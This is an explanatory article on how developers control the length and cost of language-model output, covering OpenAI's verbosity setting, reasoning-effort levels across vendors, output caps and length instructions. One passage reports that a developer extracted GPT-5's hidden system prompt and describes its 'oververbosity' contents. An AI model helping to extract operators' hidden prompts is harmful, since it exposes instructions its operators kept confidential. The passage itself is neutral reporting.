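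The 13-fold fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score already accounts for answer length, because that cost includes all the tokens a model writes to reach the score. A model that needs more tokens has to be cheaper per token to produce the same fall. It would therefore count length twice to adjust the fall for the fivefold yearly growth in output that Epoch reported for reasoning models in 2025 and conclude that costs still fall by more than half each year.

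The savings can disappear when developers ask models to do more. Suppose the company replaces its classifier with an agent that looks up the customer's account, compares the two charges, checks the refund policy and drafts a reply. If this takes 13 calls of about the same size instead of one, a 13-fold fall in price leaves the bill unchanged. Large agent systems can make many more calls. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model working on parts of a larger job. The subagents' reports also become input for the coordinating model, so unnecessary text costs money when one model writes it and again when another reads it.

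For a simple classifier on a small model, there is already little financial pressure to keep answers short. Short answers save $170 per million tickets on GPT-6 Luna, less than the cost of an afternoon of a developer's time. Lower token prices don't make answers arrive sooner, however, and developers who need speed can pay heavily for it. OpenAI's fastest service for the GPT-6.2 models, called Ultrafast, costs three times the standard rate, and will cost six times that rate from 1 March 2027.

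## What does OpenAI's verbosity setting do?

OpenAI introduced the verbosity setting with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It is a parameter, a named option that a developer's program sends with the prompt, and it controls how much detail the model puts in the visible answer by default. It can be low, medium or high, and the model uses medium if a request leaves it out.

The setting applies to a single request, so one company can use different values for different jobs. The company with the support tickets could use the same model for its classifier and the help window on its website, with verbosity set to low for the first and high for the second. OpenAI suggests low for terse interfaces, and high for teaching, audits and handing work to someone else. It also advises developers to change the parameter rather than their prompts, so they don't have to maintain several versions of a prompt that differ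 only in the length they specify.

OpenAI has two main APIs that return text, and the parameter goes in a different place in each. In the newer one, the Responses API, it belongs to a group of text options:

`"text": {"verbosity": "low"}`

In the older one, Chat Completions, it stands on its own:

`"verbosity": "low"`

At launch, a developer complained in *GPT-5 update Documentation Errors*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the Responses documentation made verbosity look like a separate parameter and that requests written that way returned an error. The developer also found that older models such as o3 accepted only the value `medium`. A program that let users switch between models therefore had to track which ones supported the setting.

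### Instructions override the setting

When the verbosity setting conflicts with an explicit instruction, the model should follow the instruction. OpenAI's example is a request for a five-paragraph essay. The model should write five paragraphs at every verbosity level, but their length may vary with the setting because the request didn't specify it.

The setting therefore matters most when the prompt leaves the length open. If the ticket classifier's prompt asks for one word, the model should return one word at low, medium and high. If the prompt asks for a label and a one-sentence reason, the setting can still affect the length of the sentence. If the prompt asks only which queue the ticket belongs in, the model could add a greeting, an explanation and a list of suggestions, and a lower setting should remove some of them.

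OpenAI says on a help page that the verbosity setting influences the level of detail "but not hard limits", so low verbosity doesn't guarantee a short answer. One of the page's sample requests combines low verbosity with a cap of 200 output tokens, and only the cap would cut off a longer answer.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a guide to a later model, describes the setting a little differently. In this description, verbosity defines "a general token range at the system prompt level", and developer and user prompts can adjust the length within that range. Taken literally, this means that a request for a 3,000-word report at low verbosity might produce a much shorter one, but the five-paragraph rule suggests that the model would follow the request. The guide doesn't give the ranges, so a developer who wants an unusually long or short answer should test the setting.

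### OpenAI's demonstrations

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it published the model's answers to "Why is the sky blue?" at each verbosity level. The low answer has about 87 words and the medium answer about 95. They make almost the same points: air scatters blue light more than red, several things keep the sky from looking violet, and sunsets look red because the light travels through more air. The medium answer adds a formula and puts the reasons the sky doesn't look violet in a bulleted list. The high answer has about 267 words, with headings and extra facts about haze, polarized sunglasses and the sky on Mars.

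In this example, the lowest setting made the answer only about 8% shorter than the default. The answer was still much longer than necessary, since one sentence about scattering would have answered the question.

OpenAI published two more demonstrations, this time with token counts, using the smaller GPT-5 mini. One prompt asked for a poem about a boy and his first pet dog, and the other asked for a Python program that sorts a million random numbers. The word and line counts below are approximate.

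| Setting | Poem, words | Poem, output tokens | Program, lines of code | Program, output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 | 560 | 14 | 575 |
| Medium | 425 | 849 | 20 | 943 |
| High | 740 | 1,288 | 76 | 2,381 |

Compared with the default, low verbosity reduced output tokens by 34% for the poem and 39% for the program. At GPT-5 mini's launch price of $2 per million output tokens, that would save $578 on a million poems and $736 on a million programs. High verbosity increased output tokens by 52% for the poem and 152% for the program.

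The visible text changed more than these counts suggest. OpenAI's script recorded all output tokens, including any used for reasoning. If a token is about three quarters of a word, the three poems contain roughly 250, 570 and 990 tokens, about 300 fewer than the script recorded at each level. The extra tokens were presumably reasoning. If so, low verbosity cut the poem by more than half but the billed output by only a third. The 575 tokens recorded for the sorting program probably included reasoning too, because 14 short lines of code would take far fewer.

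This estimate is rough, but it fits the explanation in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 guide that reasoning stays mostly the same when verbosity changes. Lowering verbosity from medium to low would have cut the poem's bill by about 55% with no reasoning tokens, and by about 9% with 3,000.

OpenAI ran each prompt once at each level. A second run at the same setting would produce a different poem, possibly of a rather different length, and the published results don't show how much the length varies between runs. A developer fitting product descriptions into a page layout would need to know this for the low setting. The low poem mostly rhymes and the two longer ones don't, but three poems are too few to tell whether the setting caused the difference.

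OpenAI describes the poem's token count as rising "roughly linearly" with verbosity, but each step up multiplied it by about 1.5. The sorting program's token count grew by factors of 1.6 and 2.5. Because there are only three named levels, with one run at each, neither a linear nor a multiplicative description is much use for predicting the length of the next answer.

### Did the answers stay correct?

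OpenAI concludes from the sorting example that the setting changes the length and depth of answers "while preserving correctness and reasoning quality". The example is weak evidence for this. Python has a built-in command for sorting, so even a very short program would probably work, and OpenAI's published code prints the three programs without running them.

All three programs sort a million random numbers, but they differ in what they do as well as in their comments and explanations. At the low setting, GPT-5 mini wrote a script that generates the numbers, times the sorting, and prints the first and last ten results. At medium, the script also checks that the finished list is in order. At high, the script lets the user choose how many numbers to sort and which method to use, and it can use NumPy, a library for fast numerical work.

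The low program also produces new random numbers on each run. The medium program fixes the seed, the starting value for the random number generator, so it produces the same million numbers every time unless the user edits the code. Fixed numbers are useful for comparing sorting speeds but would be a serious fault in a program that draws lottery winners. The prompt didn't specify either behavior, so both programs are acceptable answers, but a developer who changes a coding tool's verbosity should expect changes in what the code does.

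The high answer appears to contain a mistake. In the notes after the program, GPT-5 mini suggests omitting the seed to get different numbers each time. But if the user omits the seed option, the program uses a seed of zero and produces the same numbers every time. The advice is correct only if "omit" means deleting the seeding from the code. The medium program includes similar advice in a comment beside the line that sets the seed, and that advice is correct because removing the line produces different numbers on each run. The low program sets no seed. Each additional feature or explanation is something else that can be wrong, but one mistake in one run doesn't show that high verbosity causes errors.

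The program from the low setting isn't minimal either. It includes timings and sample results that the prompt didn't ask for, when two lines of Python would have been enough. The reply no longer contains prose, but it is still wrapped in Markdown code markers, so a program that tried to run the whole reply would fail.

OpenAI says in its GPT-5.2 guide that more concise answers "can either improve or diminish answer quality, depending on your use case". It recommends low verbosity for concise answers and focused code such as SQL queries (requests to a database), and high verbosity for thorough explanations of documents or for reorganizing a lot of code.

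### What have independent researchers measured?

The most relevant independent test is *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at a Korean university gave GPT-5 the 46 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. They transcribed the questions within two hours of the exam's release so that no model could have seen them in training. They tested all twelve combinations of four reasoning effort levels and the three verbosity levels.

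Pyeon and colleagues found that raising verbosity had a negligible effect on the score and that nearly all the gains came from higher effort. This agrees with OpenAI's description of verbosity as a control on the final answer, not on the reasoning behind it.

However, the experiment was a poor test of whether short answers are less accurate. The prompt told the model to show its reasoning and calculations and to put the final answer on the last line. Under OpenAI's rule, those instructions override the verbosity setting, so a model at low verbosity still had to write out a solution, although it could write a shorter one. This matters most at the lowest effort level, where the model does little reasoning beforehand and the written solution may help it reach the answer. A prompt that did not ask for the working might have produced a larger effect.

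The scores would also have hidden small differences. One question is worth about two points out of 100, and GPT-5 already scored close to full marks at its default settings in the main experiment. Pyeon and colleagues show the scores for the twelve combinations only in a chart, with no margin of error. They graded only the final answers, so an explanation could have become less clear or less complete without affecting the score.

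The paper is even less useful for measuring length. Its discussion reports about 60 to 268 tokens per question. But GPT-5 at default settings cost $1.74 for 46 questions, which implies well over 3,000 tokens per question at $10 per million output tokens. Pyeon and colleagues also name medium effort with "minimal" verbosity as the most efficient combination, although the verbosity setting has no such value. They may have swapped the two labels. If so, the most efficient combination was minimal effort with medium verbosity, the default, and the result is not evidence for lowering verbosity.

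Other studies have used the setting without comparing its levels. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, a study of patients with bleeding in the brain, fixed verbosity at low to keep the output concise and reduce unnecessary variation. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* tested four levels of reasoning effort and otherwise kept the API's defaults.

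A convincing test wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers would send a few hundred varied prompts several times at each verbosity level, without instructions about length, and count visible and reasoning tokens separately. Graders would then check the final answers and the facts in the explanations. Until someone publishes such a test, most figures for how much the setting shortens answers come from OpenAI's own examples, where the visible text was 8% to 55% shorter at low than at medium.

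### How does the setting reach the model?

OpenAI says that verbosity works "at the system prompt level", which suggests that the API turns the chosen value into an instruction that the model reads along with the developer's instructions. Outside developers have reported what that instruction looks like, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed their accounts.

*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) showed that GPT-5 receives at least some text that the developer didn't write. Willison, a software developer, asked the model for the current date through the API and got the right one, which it could not have learned in training. When Willison added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it answered in French and still gave the date.

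Willison also published a longer hidden prompt that Tommy Hughes had extracted from the model. It sets a "desired oververbosity" of 3 for the final answer. On this scale, 1 means only the minimum needed to satisfy the request, and 10 means as much detail as possible, with context and perhaps several examples. The prompt describes the number as a default that any length requirement from the developer or user overrides.

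If the text is genuine, the model follows explicit instructions because the hidden prompt tells it to, and it can exceed the intended length because the number is only guidance. The setting would then be a standardized version of the "be concise" instruction that developers already write in their prompts.

Willison suspects that the extracted prompt is accurate, but he couldn't reproduce the extraction, and the other evidence is not conclusive. Similar wording had appeared in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. When asked about its "oververbosity", GPT-5 gave a level of about 3 out of 10, which matches the extracted prompt, but a model can also generate a plausible number without having been given one.

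The reported prompt also includes a statement that GPT-5 is working through an API and that its output may need to be "parsed by code or displayed". That would give the model some information about its reader. OpenAI said in its behavior guidelines that models in API applications often lack such information. But the prompt's wording covers both the ticket classifier and the help window, so it doesn't specify which one the model is writing for.

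A second unconfirmed account, about GPT-5.1, comes from *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. A developer reported that low verbosity had no effect when reasoning was off and that the model seemed to stay at medium. The post contains no sample answers or token counts. A reply disputed the diagnosis, stating that the hidden instruction changed with the verbosity setting regardless of reasoning effort. According to the reply, low became 1 on the ten-point scale, medium 2 and high 5.

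Both people could be right. If low and medium are only one step apart, the instruction could reach the model and still make little visible difference. The reply also describes a permanent hidden instruction to be concise and information-dense, which would shorten answers at medium and narrow the gap further. This is speculation based on two unverified reports, but a developer can quickly check whether low shortens answers by sending the same prompt 20 times at each level and comparing the lengths. If low makes no difference, the reply suggests a more direct instruction, such as a limit of one sentence and 15 words.

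### What OpenAI advises for GPT-6.2

As of December 2026, OpenAI still offers the same three levels and calls verbosity "the main lever for balancing brevity against completeness". For the GPT-6.2 models, it recommends using the setting to control the default level of detail and the prompt to specify any required content, structure and length.

OpenAI's sample request asks GPT-6.2 Astra to summarize an incident for the next engineer on call, with verbosity set to low. The prompt lists the facts: an online checkout slowed from 220 milliseconds to 4.8 seconds in one region, the likely trigger was an overload that followed a software update, and engineers have already reversed the change. Low verbosity should produce a compact summary, but it doesn't specify which facts the summary must keep. If the summary leaves out the reversal, the next engineer could waste time repeating it. If that fact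 is essential, the prompt should say to include it.

For the ticket classifier, this advice would mean setting verbosity to low and using the prompt to list the three permitted labels and request a one-sentence explanation. The setting would discourage text beyond the complete answer defined in the prompt.

OpenAI also tells developers who are moving an existing product to GPT-6.2 to check whether broad instructions such as "Be concise" still help. *Using GPT-6.2* explains that Astra already writes more concisely by default than earlier models. Combining that default with low verbosity and an old instruction to be brief could presumably remove details the reader needs.

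The advice for earlier models had a slightly different emphasis. In its *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide*, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5 sometimes wrote more than developers wanted in its final message, and suggested either lowering verbosity or adding an instruction to the system prompt. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI recommended clear limits in the prompt even though the setting existed. Its sample instructions allow three to six sentences or up to five bullets for a typical answer, and two sentences for a simple yes-or-no question with a short explanation. Such limits are still compatible with the GPT-6.2 advice because they specify a length, whereas "Be concise" leaves the length almost as open as the setting does.

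### A separate model for chat

In 2025, OpenAI also addressed the different needs of chat and software by offering a separate model for each. ChatGPT used several models, including one that answered without reasoning first. OpenAI offered that model in the API as gpt-5-chat-latest, at the same price per token as GPT-5. Developers could also run the main API model with minimal reasoning, but OpenAI described it as a different model from the chat one and "better tuned for developers".

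A company building a chat product could therefore choose the model OpenAI had tuned for conversation, and a company sorting tickets could choose the one tuned for software. The chat model did not accept the verbosity setting at launch, according to a developer in *GPT-5 update Documentation Errors*. OpenAI's help page later listed the chat version of GPT-5.2 among the models that accepted it.

Developers still needed the verbosity setting even though OpenAI had tuned separate models for them. OpenAI introduced the setting on those models, and it later had to advise developers on what to do when GPT-5 wrote too much. A choice between two models is also too coarse for many programs. The support company's classifier and its help window both use the API, and even within the help window, one customer may want a full explanation while another wants only the date of a refund.

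OpenAI still offers a chat model but doesn't recommend it for most finished products. It scheduled the chat versions of GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 for shutdown in July and August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a single name, chat-latest, now points to a current ChatGPT model and changes as ChatGPT does. When OpenAI updated that model on 7 October 2026, it recommended the GPT-6 family for production use and suggested chat-latest for developers who want to test the newest chat improvements.

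The day before, OpenAI had released the Decisions API, a more specialized product for software. It uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text and images into typed answers, which are answers in the form the developer's program expects. OpenAI says it is ten times as fast as the Responses API. Developers who use it for a job like sorting tickets don't need to ask a model for shorter prose.

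## Does lower reasoning effort shorten the answer?

Lowering a model's effort setting mainly reduces its reasoning and often leaves the visible answer about as long as before. Developers can't rely on lower effort to shorten answers, but it can save more money than lower verbosity does when reasoning makes up most of the bill.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer such a setting, and a program sends it along with the prompt. Anthropic and Google call reasoning "thinking", and Google calls its setting a thinking level. A request for low effort looks like this in OpenAI's Responses API:

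`"reasoning": {"effort": "low"}`

In Anthropic's API, it is

`"output_config": {"effort": "low"}`

and in Google's,

`"generation_config": {"thinking_level": "low"}`

### Levels and defaults

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol accept five reasoning effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. OpenAI suggests starting at medium with GPT-6.2 Sol, which was the default on the previous version, GPT-6.1 Sol. It recommends low for classification, extraction and routine rewriting, so low is the natural choice for the ticket classifier.

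Anthropic's guide *Effort* lists the same five effort levels for the newest Claude models. Most of these models default to high. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, one level lower than Opus 5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for jobs such as sorting and routing, also defaults to medium.

| Model | Default level | Can developers turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Medium is the suggested start for Sol | No |
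| GPT-6 Luna | Medium | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | Only the reasoning before the response, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Yes, at high effort or below |

Google's *Gemini thinking* lists three levels of reasoning effort for Gemini 3.8 Flash: low, medium (the default) and high. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, has four, including an xhigh level above high, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026).

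Effort levels with the same name can differ between models. Medium on a Claude model may not produce the same amount of reasoning as medium on a GPT model, and Anthropic calibrates some of its models differently from their predecessors.

### How a level changes the output

Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that Anthropic trains each model to behave differently at each effort level, and that the model receives the chosen level as input along with the prompt. The level guides the model, much like the verbosity number that outside developers reported finding in GPT-5's hidden prompt, but doesn't limit the number of tokens.

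Hallie divides the output of a coding session into reasoning, tool calls and text for the user. A tool call is a structured request for the developer's program to do something, such as open a file or look up a customer's account, and return the result to the model. Anthropic bills all three at the same rate. At higher effort, Claude reads more files, runs more tests and checks more of its work before it reports back. In Hallie's illustration, a single prompt produces about seven times as many tokens at high effort as at a lower level, which gives an idea of the possible scale but not an average.

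According to Hallie, Claude at lower effort is more likely to ask the user for context than to use tokens finding the answer itself. This may be fine in a coding tool, where a person can reply. If the ticket classifier asks which of two charges the customer means, its question will be short, but no one will answer it and the program will reject it as an invalid label.

The saving also depends on how hard the task is. OpenAI says that its models use fewer reasoning tokens on simple tasks at any level, and Hallie says that higher effort generally doesn't inflate Claude's token use on them. If so, a developer whose tickets are all easy has little reasoning to cut. But a model may still use many reasoning tokens when the task needs few. Copes (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model*, tried the model on a few jobs, including two small coding tasks and rewriting a commit message (a short note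 describing a change to code). It got every answer right but used many reasoning tokens on the short ones.

Changing the effort level partway through a conversation can make caching fail. Anthropic warns that setting a new level for the whole request changes the text the model receives, so stored results from earlier turns may no longer apply. On several recent models, developers can avoid this by attaching the new level to a later message. OpenAI offers a similar method for GPT-6 models. The support company's help window could then start a conversation at low effort and move to high when a customer disputes a charge, without paying full price to reprocess the earlier turns.

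### One setting or two

OpenAI has separate settings for reasoning effort and verbosity, so a developer can ask for a lot of reasoning and a short answer. High effort and low verbosity would suit the support company if it wanted a program to compare a customer's two charges with the refund policy and return only the number of the charge to refund. The developer might choose low effort and high verbosity to explain a simple refund rule to a new customer.

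If a single setting controlled both reasoning effort and answer length, developers would have to choose between careful reasoning with a long answer and little reasoning with a short one. They would then have to use an instruction in the prompt to correct the length.

A single setting makes more sense for an agent that works through many steps, because much of its output may be reasoning and tool calls that nobody reads. Its developer may want it to do less work overall, and lowering one setting is easier than limiting reasoning, tool calls and progress reports separately.

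OpenAI also has a pro mode, which puts more work into a single final answer. Developers turn it on separately from effort and can combine it with low verbosity. OpenAI bills all the tokens used for that work at the model's normal rates, so a one-word answer in pro mode could cost far more than a page of text at low effort.

Google's setting covers less than Anthropic's. In *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) describe the thinking level as controlling the maximum depth of reasoning. They treat the levels as relative guidelines that don't guarantee a specific token count.

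A sample response in Google's guide shows how much output can remain when only the reasoning is cut. The prompt is a puzzle about three people who live in houses of different colors. The response used 297 reasoning tokens and 171 tokens of visible answer, but the solution fits in about a dozen words: Alice lives in the green house, Bob in the red and Carol in the blue. Halving the reasoning would cut the generated tokens by 32%, compared with 18% for halving the visible answer. Google offers the thinking level as a way to reduce reasoning, so a developer who wants a shorter answer would presumably have to ask for it in the prompt.

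Companies also count tokens differently. Google lists reasoning tokens separately from output tokens, while OpenAI includes them in the output total and reports how many there were. A developer who compares only the figures labeled "output" would miss nearly two thirds of the tokens Gemini generated in this example.

### Anthropic's statements about reply length

Anthropic gives developers two different accounts of how effort affects visible text. In its general description, it says the setting affects all the tokens in a response, including text, explanations, tool calls and reasoning. It adds that effort works even when reasoning is off, which makes sense only if the setting also affects something besides reasoning.

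For Claude Opus 5, however, the same guide says that changing effort "does not reliably shorten responses". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* explains that effort controls how much the model thinks "rather than how much it says", and advises developers to ask for the length they want. This advice matters more for Opus 5 because its default replies to users are longer than those of earlier Opus models. Anthropic says that effort "barely changes" the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies, and gives the same recommendations for Claude Mythos 5.2.

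These statements may be partly compatible, because an agent's visible text includes more than its final reply. Anthropic says that when Claude uses tools at lower effort, it makes fewer tool calls, starts without announcing what it will do, and confirms briefly when it has finished. At higher effort, it may explain its plan first, summarize its changes in detail, and put more comments in its code.

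Suppose the company's refund agent makes eight tool calls at high effort, announces each one in 30 tokens, and ends with a 150-token reply to the customer, for a total of 390 tokens of visible text. At low effort, it might make four calls without announcing them, which would cut the visible text by 62% even if the reply stayed at 150 tokens. The ticket classifier has no tool calls to announce, so lower effort may reduce only its reasoning.

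This explanation only partly resolves the conflict. A brief confirmation at the end of a job is also a reply, and the claim about text in the general description isn't limited to tool use. Anthropic may have written that description with earlier models in mind. Claude Opus 4.7 follows effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, and at lower levels it does only what the user asked. On a model like that, lower effort could well remove unrequested advice from an answer.

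For Opus 5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the specific guidance deserves more weight than the general description because it addresses reply length directly. Developers using these models should expect lower effort to reduce reasoning and the number of tool calls, but not to shorten the reply. Anthropic's effort guide has no such warning for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. Opus 5.5 may have inherited this behavior from Opus 5, but that can't be determined from the guide, which gives no measured reply lengths at different effort levels for any model.

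In YapBench's independent tests on easy questions, too, turning reasoning on or off barely changed the excess length of most models' replies. Moving between two effort levels is usually a smaller change, so it would presumably affect the visible answers to such questions even less.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and wrote longer replies with reasoning off. Turning reasoning down can lengthen an answer if the model works through the problem in the visible text instead, but the benchmark doesn't show whether DeepSeek did this.

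### Reasoning that developers can't remove

On some of the strongest models, developers can lower reasoning but can't turn it off. OpenAI's API rejects requests that set effort to "none" on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's API returns an error for requests that try to disable reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5, whatever the effort level.

Even at low effort, this reasoning can cost much more than a short answer. Suppose GPT-6.2 Sol uses 300 reasoning tokens on each support ticket and then returns a two-token label. At $10 per million output tokens, the output for a million tickets costs $3,020, including $20 for the labels. GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off would produce the same labels for $1, if it can sort the tickets accurately. Both totals exclude prompt costs.

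A model can spend reasoning on a very easy question even at low effort. In an older example from OpenAI's guide, the model answers a low-effort request for the capital of France with a six-word sentence. The API also returns a 74-word summary of the hidden reasoning, though the raw reasoning may be longer or shorter. According to the summary, the model spent some of that reasoning deciding how much to say. It considered adding "a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known, but decided to keep the answer direct.

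Even a model whose reasoning can't be turned off doesn't always use hidden reasoning tokens. Anthropic says that at lower effort levels, Claude can skip reasoning entirely on simpler problems. Opus 5.5 might therefore label an obvious billing complaint without any hidden tokens but reason at length about an ambiguous one. The developer saves money on easy tickets but can't budget for exactly the same cost on each ticket.

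The minimum reasoning effort has risen on several product lines. Developers could disable reasoning on Opus 5 at high effort or below, but can't on Opus 5.5. Google offered a "minimal" level on Gemini 3.6 Flash but dropped it from Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Some cheaper models, including GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, still let developers turn reasoning off, which suits a job like the ticket classifier.

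Turning reasoning off can also cause formatting problems. Anthropic says that with reasoning disabled, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the program never runs it. The model may also include internal tags, such as those that mark its reasoning, in the visible reply. The ticket classifier's program would reject a correct label with a stray tag in front of it. For most tasks, Anthropic recommends keeping reasoning on at low effort, which performs better than disabling it and costs about the same.

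### What more effort buys

In the Korean exam study of November 2025, Pyeon and colleagues also tested GPT-5 at different effort levels. Raising effort from minimal to high increased its score from 82.6 to 100 points and used four to five times as many tokens. Those scores match the percentage of questions answered correctly, so GPT-5 went from 38 right answers to all 46.

Most of the improvement came before the highest effort level. High effort with high verbosity scored only about two or three points more than typical combinations with medium effort. That is about one more correct answer, a difference that could easily disappear in a second run.

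The study is less reliable on cost. In their discussion, Pyeon and colleagues attribute the fourfold to fivefold increase to the whole move from minimal to high effort. In their results, they say the increase was needed for gains of only two to five points, which makes the extra effort look like a much worse bargain. GPT-5 cost $1.74 on the exam at its default settings. If high effort multiplied that by four or five, the developer would pay about $7 to $9 and get perhaps one more question right.

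The study's token counts are too low to fit its costs and may be minutes instead. The highest count is 268, and one of the study's efficiency measures divides the score by the number of minutes the model took. A score of 100 in 268 minutes gives 0.37, the lowest efficiency reported in the discussion. The relative increase could still be right, because the researchers also say that cost rose four to five times.

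Pyeon and colleagues recommend default or minimal reasoning for large-scale use because it gives more points per dollar and per minute. Whether that is the right choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Their measure can favor a cheap setting even if it gets one question in six wrong, as GPT-5 did at its lowest score. A teacher using the model to write an answer key would probably rather pay a few dollars more and have fewer mistakes to correct.

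The study also can't show whether effort changes the length of the visible answer, because the published figures don't separate that answer from the hidden reasoning.

More recent evidence from Gemini 4 Neon also suggests that the highest levels add limited benefit. Copes concluded that xhigh rarely justifies its extra cost over high, based on scores and costs published in November 2026 by SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning on which Neon ranked second. This finding covers one model on one kind of test, and a difficult coding job could give a different result.

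The delay at xhigh can be long. *Gemini 4 Neon Targets Carbon-Level Reasoning at Lower Cost* (Voss, 2026) reports that Neon scores 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at that level and leads its coding agent index with 58.6, but takes about 56.5 seconds to produce the first token of an answer. That may be acceptable for a coding agent that works unattended, but a caller to a voice agent would probably hang up.

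Anthropic's guidance for Claude Fable 5.2 fits this pattern. Anthropic says that most of the gain in capability is already present at high effort and that the gains above it are uneven. Moving from xhigh to max costs more and takes longer, often for only a small improvement. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic warns that max can cause overthinking on some tasks that require structured output, such as a record with fixed fields. Developers often need such output, so max could make their results worse as well as more expensive.

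Newer models can do well with less effort. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and that Fable 5 at lower levels often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. A developer who chose a high level for an old model may therefore be able to lower it after switching. But in long agent jobs at low effort, even the new Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop too early.

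### The settings compared

The table shows what each setting does when a developer lowers it, according to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Setting | Reasoning | Visible text | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning effort | Fewer tokens, but developers can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol | No direct control; developers use verbosity and the prompt | No stated rule, though OpenAI suggests higher effort for work with many steps |
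| OpenAI's verbosity | Mostly unchanged | Less detail and more compact code | No stated effect |
| Anthropic's effort | Less often and less deep; Claude may skip it on simple problems | Replies barely change on Fable 5.2 and don't reliably shorten on Opus 5; work with tools brings fewer announcements and briefer confirmations | Fewer calls, with several operations combined in one |
| Google's thinking level | Less depth | No stated effect | No stated effect |

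## What must developers still control by other means?

Verbosity and effort settings influence how much a model writes, but they don't limit what an answer can cost, guarantee its format or specify which facts a short answer must keep. With verbosity set to low, the ticket classifier could still receive a greeting before the label. Developers therefore use output caps, length instructions and structured outputs. Those who run open models themselves can also change what makes the model stop.

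### Output caps

An output cap, called `max_output_tokens` in OpenAI's Responses API, is a hard limit on the number of tokens a model may write. Generation stops at the limit, even mid-sentence, so a cap limits the cost of an answer without making the model more concise.

Suppose the classifier uses a model with reasoning turned off, and the developer caps the output at five tokens because a label needs only one or two. If the model begins with a greeting, the program receives "Thank you for contacting us" and no label. A higher cap could be worse if the program searches the reply for a permitted word, because it would file the ticket under billing if generation stopped after "This is not a billing".

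On reasoning models, the cap covers more than the answer. OpenAI also counts reasoning tokens and some formatting tokens that developers never see. The API marks a response that reaches the cap "incomplete", and the developer pays for it even if it has no visible text. If GPT-6.2 Sol needs 300 reasoning tokens per ticket and the cap is 200, the output for a million tickets costs $2,000 and contains no labels.

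Developers have run into this. *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a chat application that received no text from some requests. Each empty response had used exactly 2,048 output tokens, which turned out to be a default limit. In *OpenAI Reasoning Model で max_tokens を指定したら回答が空になる罠*, another developer used GPT-5 nano to generate short answers and got an empty reply that had used 512 tokens.

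One of OpenAI's examples could fail in the same way. On its help page about length, OpenAI asks GPT-5 for a summary of about 80 words and sets a cap of 120 tokens. Eighty words take roughly 107 tokens, which leaves only about 13 for reasoning and formatting.

OpenAI's newer guide recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, then adjusting the number after seeing how many tokens the prompts use. On GPT-6.2 Sol, 25,000 output tokens cost 25 cents, so a million tickets could in theory cost $250,000. A cap that high limits extremely long responses but doesn't keep ordinary answers short.

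OpenAI has no setting for minimum length. Its older Chat Completions API supports stop sequences, which are pieces of text that end generation when the model writes them. The sequence "6." can end a numbered list after five items, but it could also cut off an answer at a figure such as 6.5. For the classifier, using a line break as the stop sequence would remove an explanation that starts on the second line, but if the first line is a greeting, the program would get only the greeting.

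### Length instructions

A developer can also state the desired length in the prompt, and an explicit request should override the verbosity setting. OpenAI and Anthropic have recommended quite different wording for these instructions.

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI suggested setting length limits in sentences and bullets. *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) gives limits for ordinary answers and a separate one for complex tasks: a short overview paragraph, then at most five bullets covering what changed, where, the risks, the next steps and any open questions. A developer can easily check whether an answer meets these limits, but a reply from the support company's help window could have the right number of bullets and still leave out the deadline for requesting a refund.

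OpenAI's later *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 addresses that problem with a sample instruction for the model to préserve required facts, decisions, caveats and next steps, and to trim introductions, repetition, generic reassurance and optional background first. This protects the refund deadline if the developer has identified it as required, but it sets no limit on length.

Anthropic recommends a more general instruction for Claude Opus 5, telling it to keep responses focused and brief, keep caveats short, and give a high-level summary unless the user specifically requests an in-depth explanation. This suits a conversation, where a customer who wants more detail can ask for it. If the system prompt is long, Anthropic suggests a short reminder near the end. But OpenAI advises stating each instruction only once, so a developer who uses both companies' models may need two versions of the prompt.

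None of these instructions would be enough for the ticket classifier. Anthropic's instruction could produce two concise, friendly sentences, which OpenAI's two-sentence limit for simple questions would also allow. A better instruction would be: "Return one of these three labels, then one sentence of at most 20 words giving the fact that decided it." Even then, the model might put the label in bold or write a 26-word sentence.

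### How accurately do models meet a requested length?

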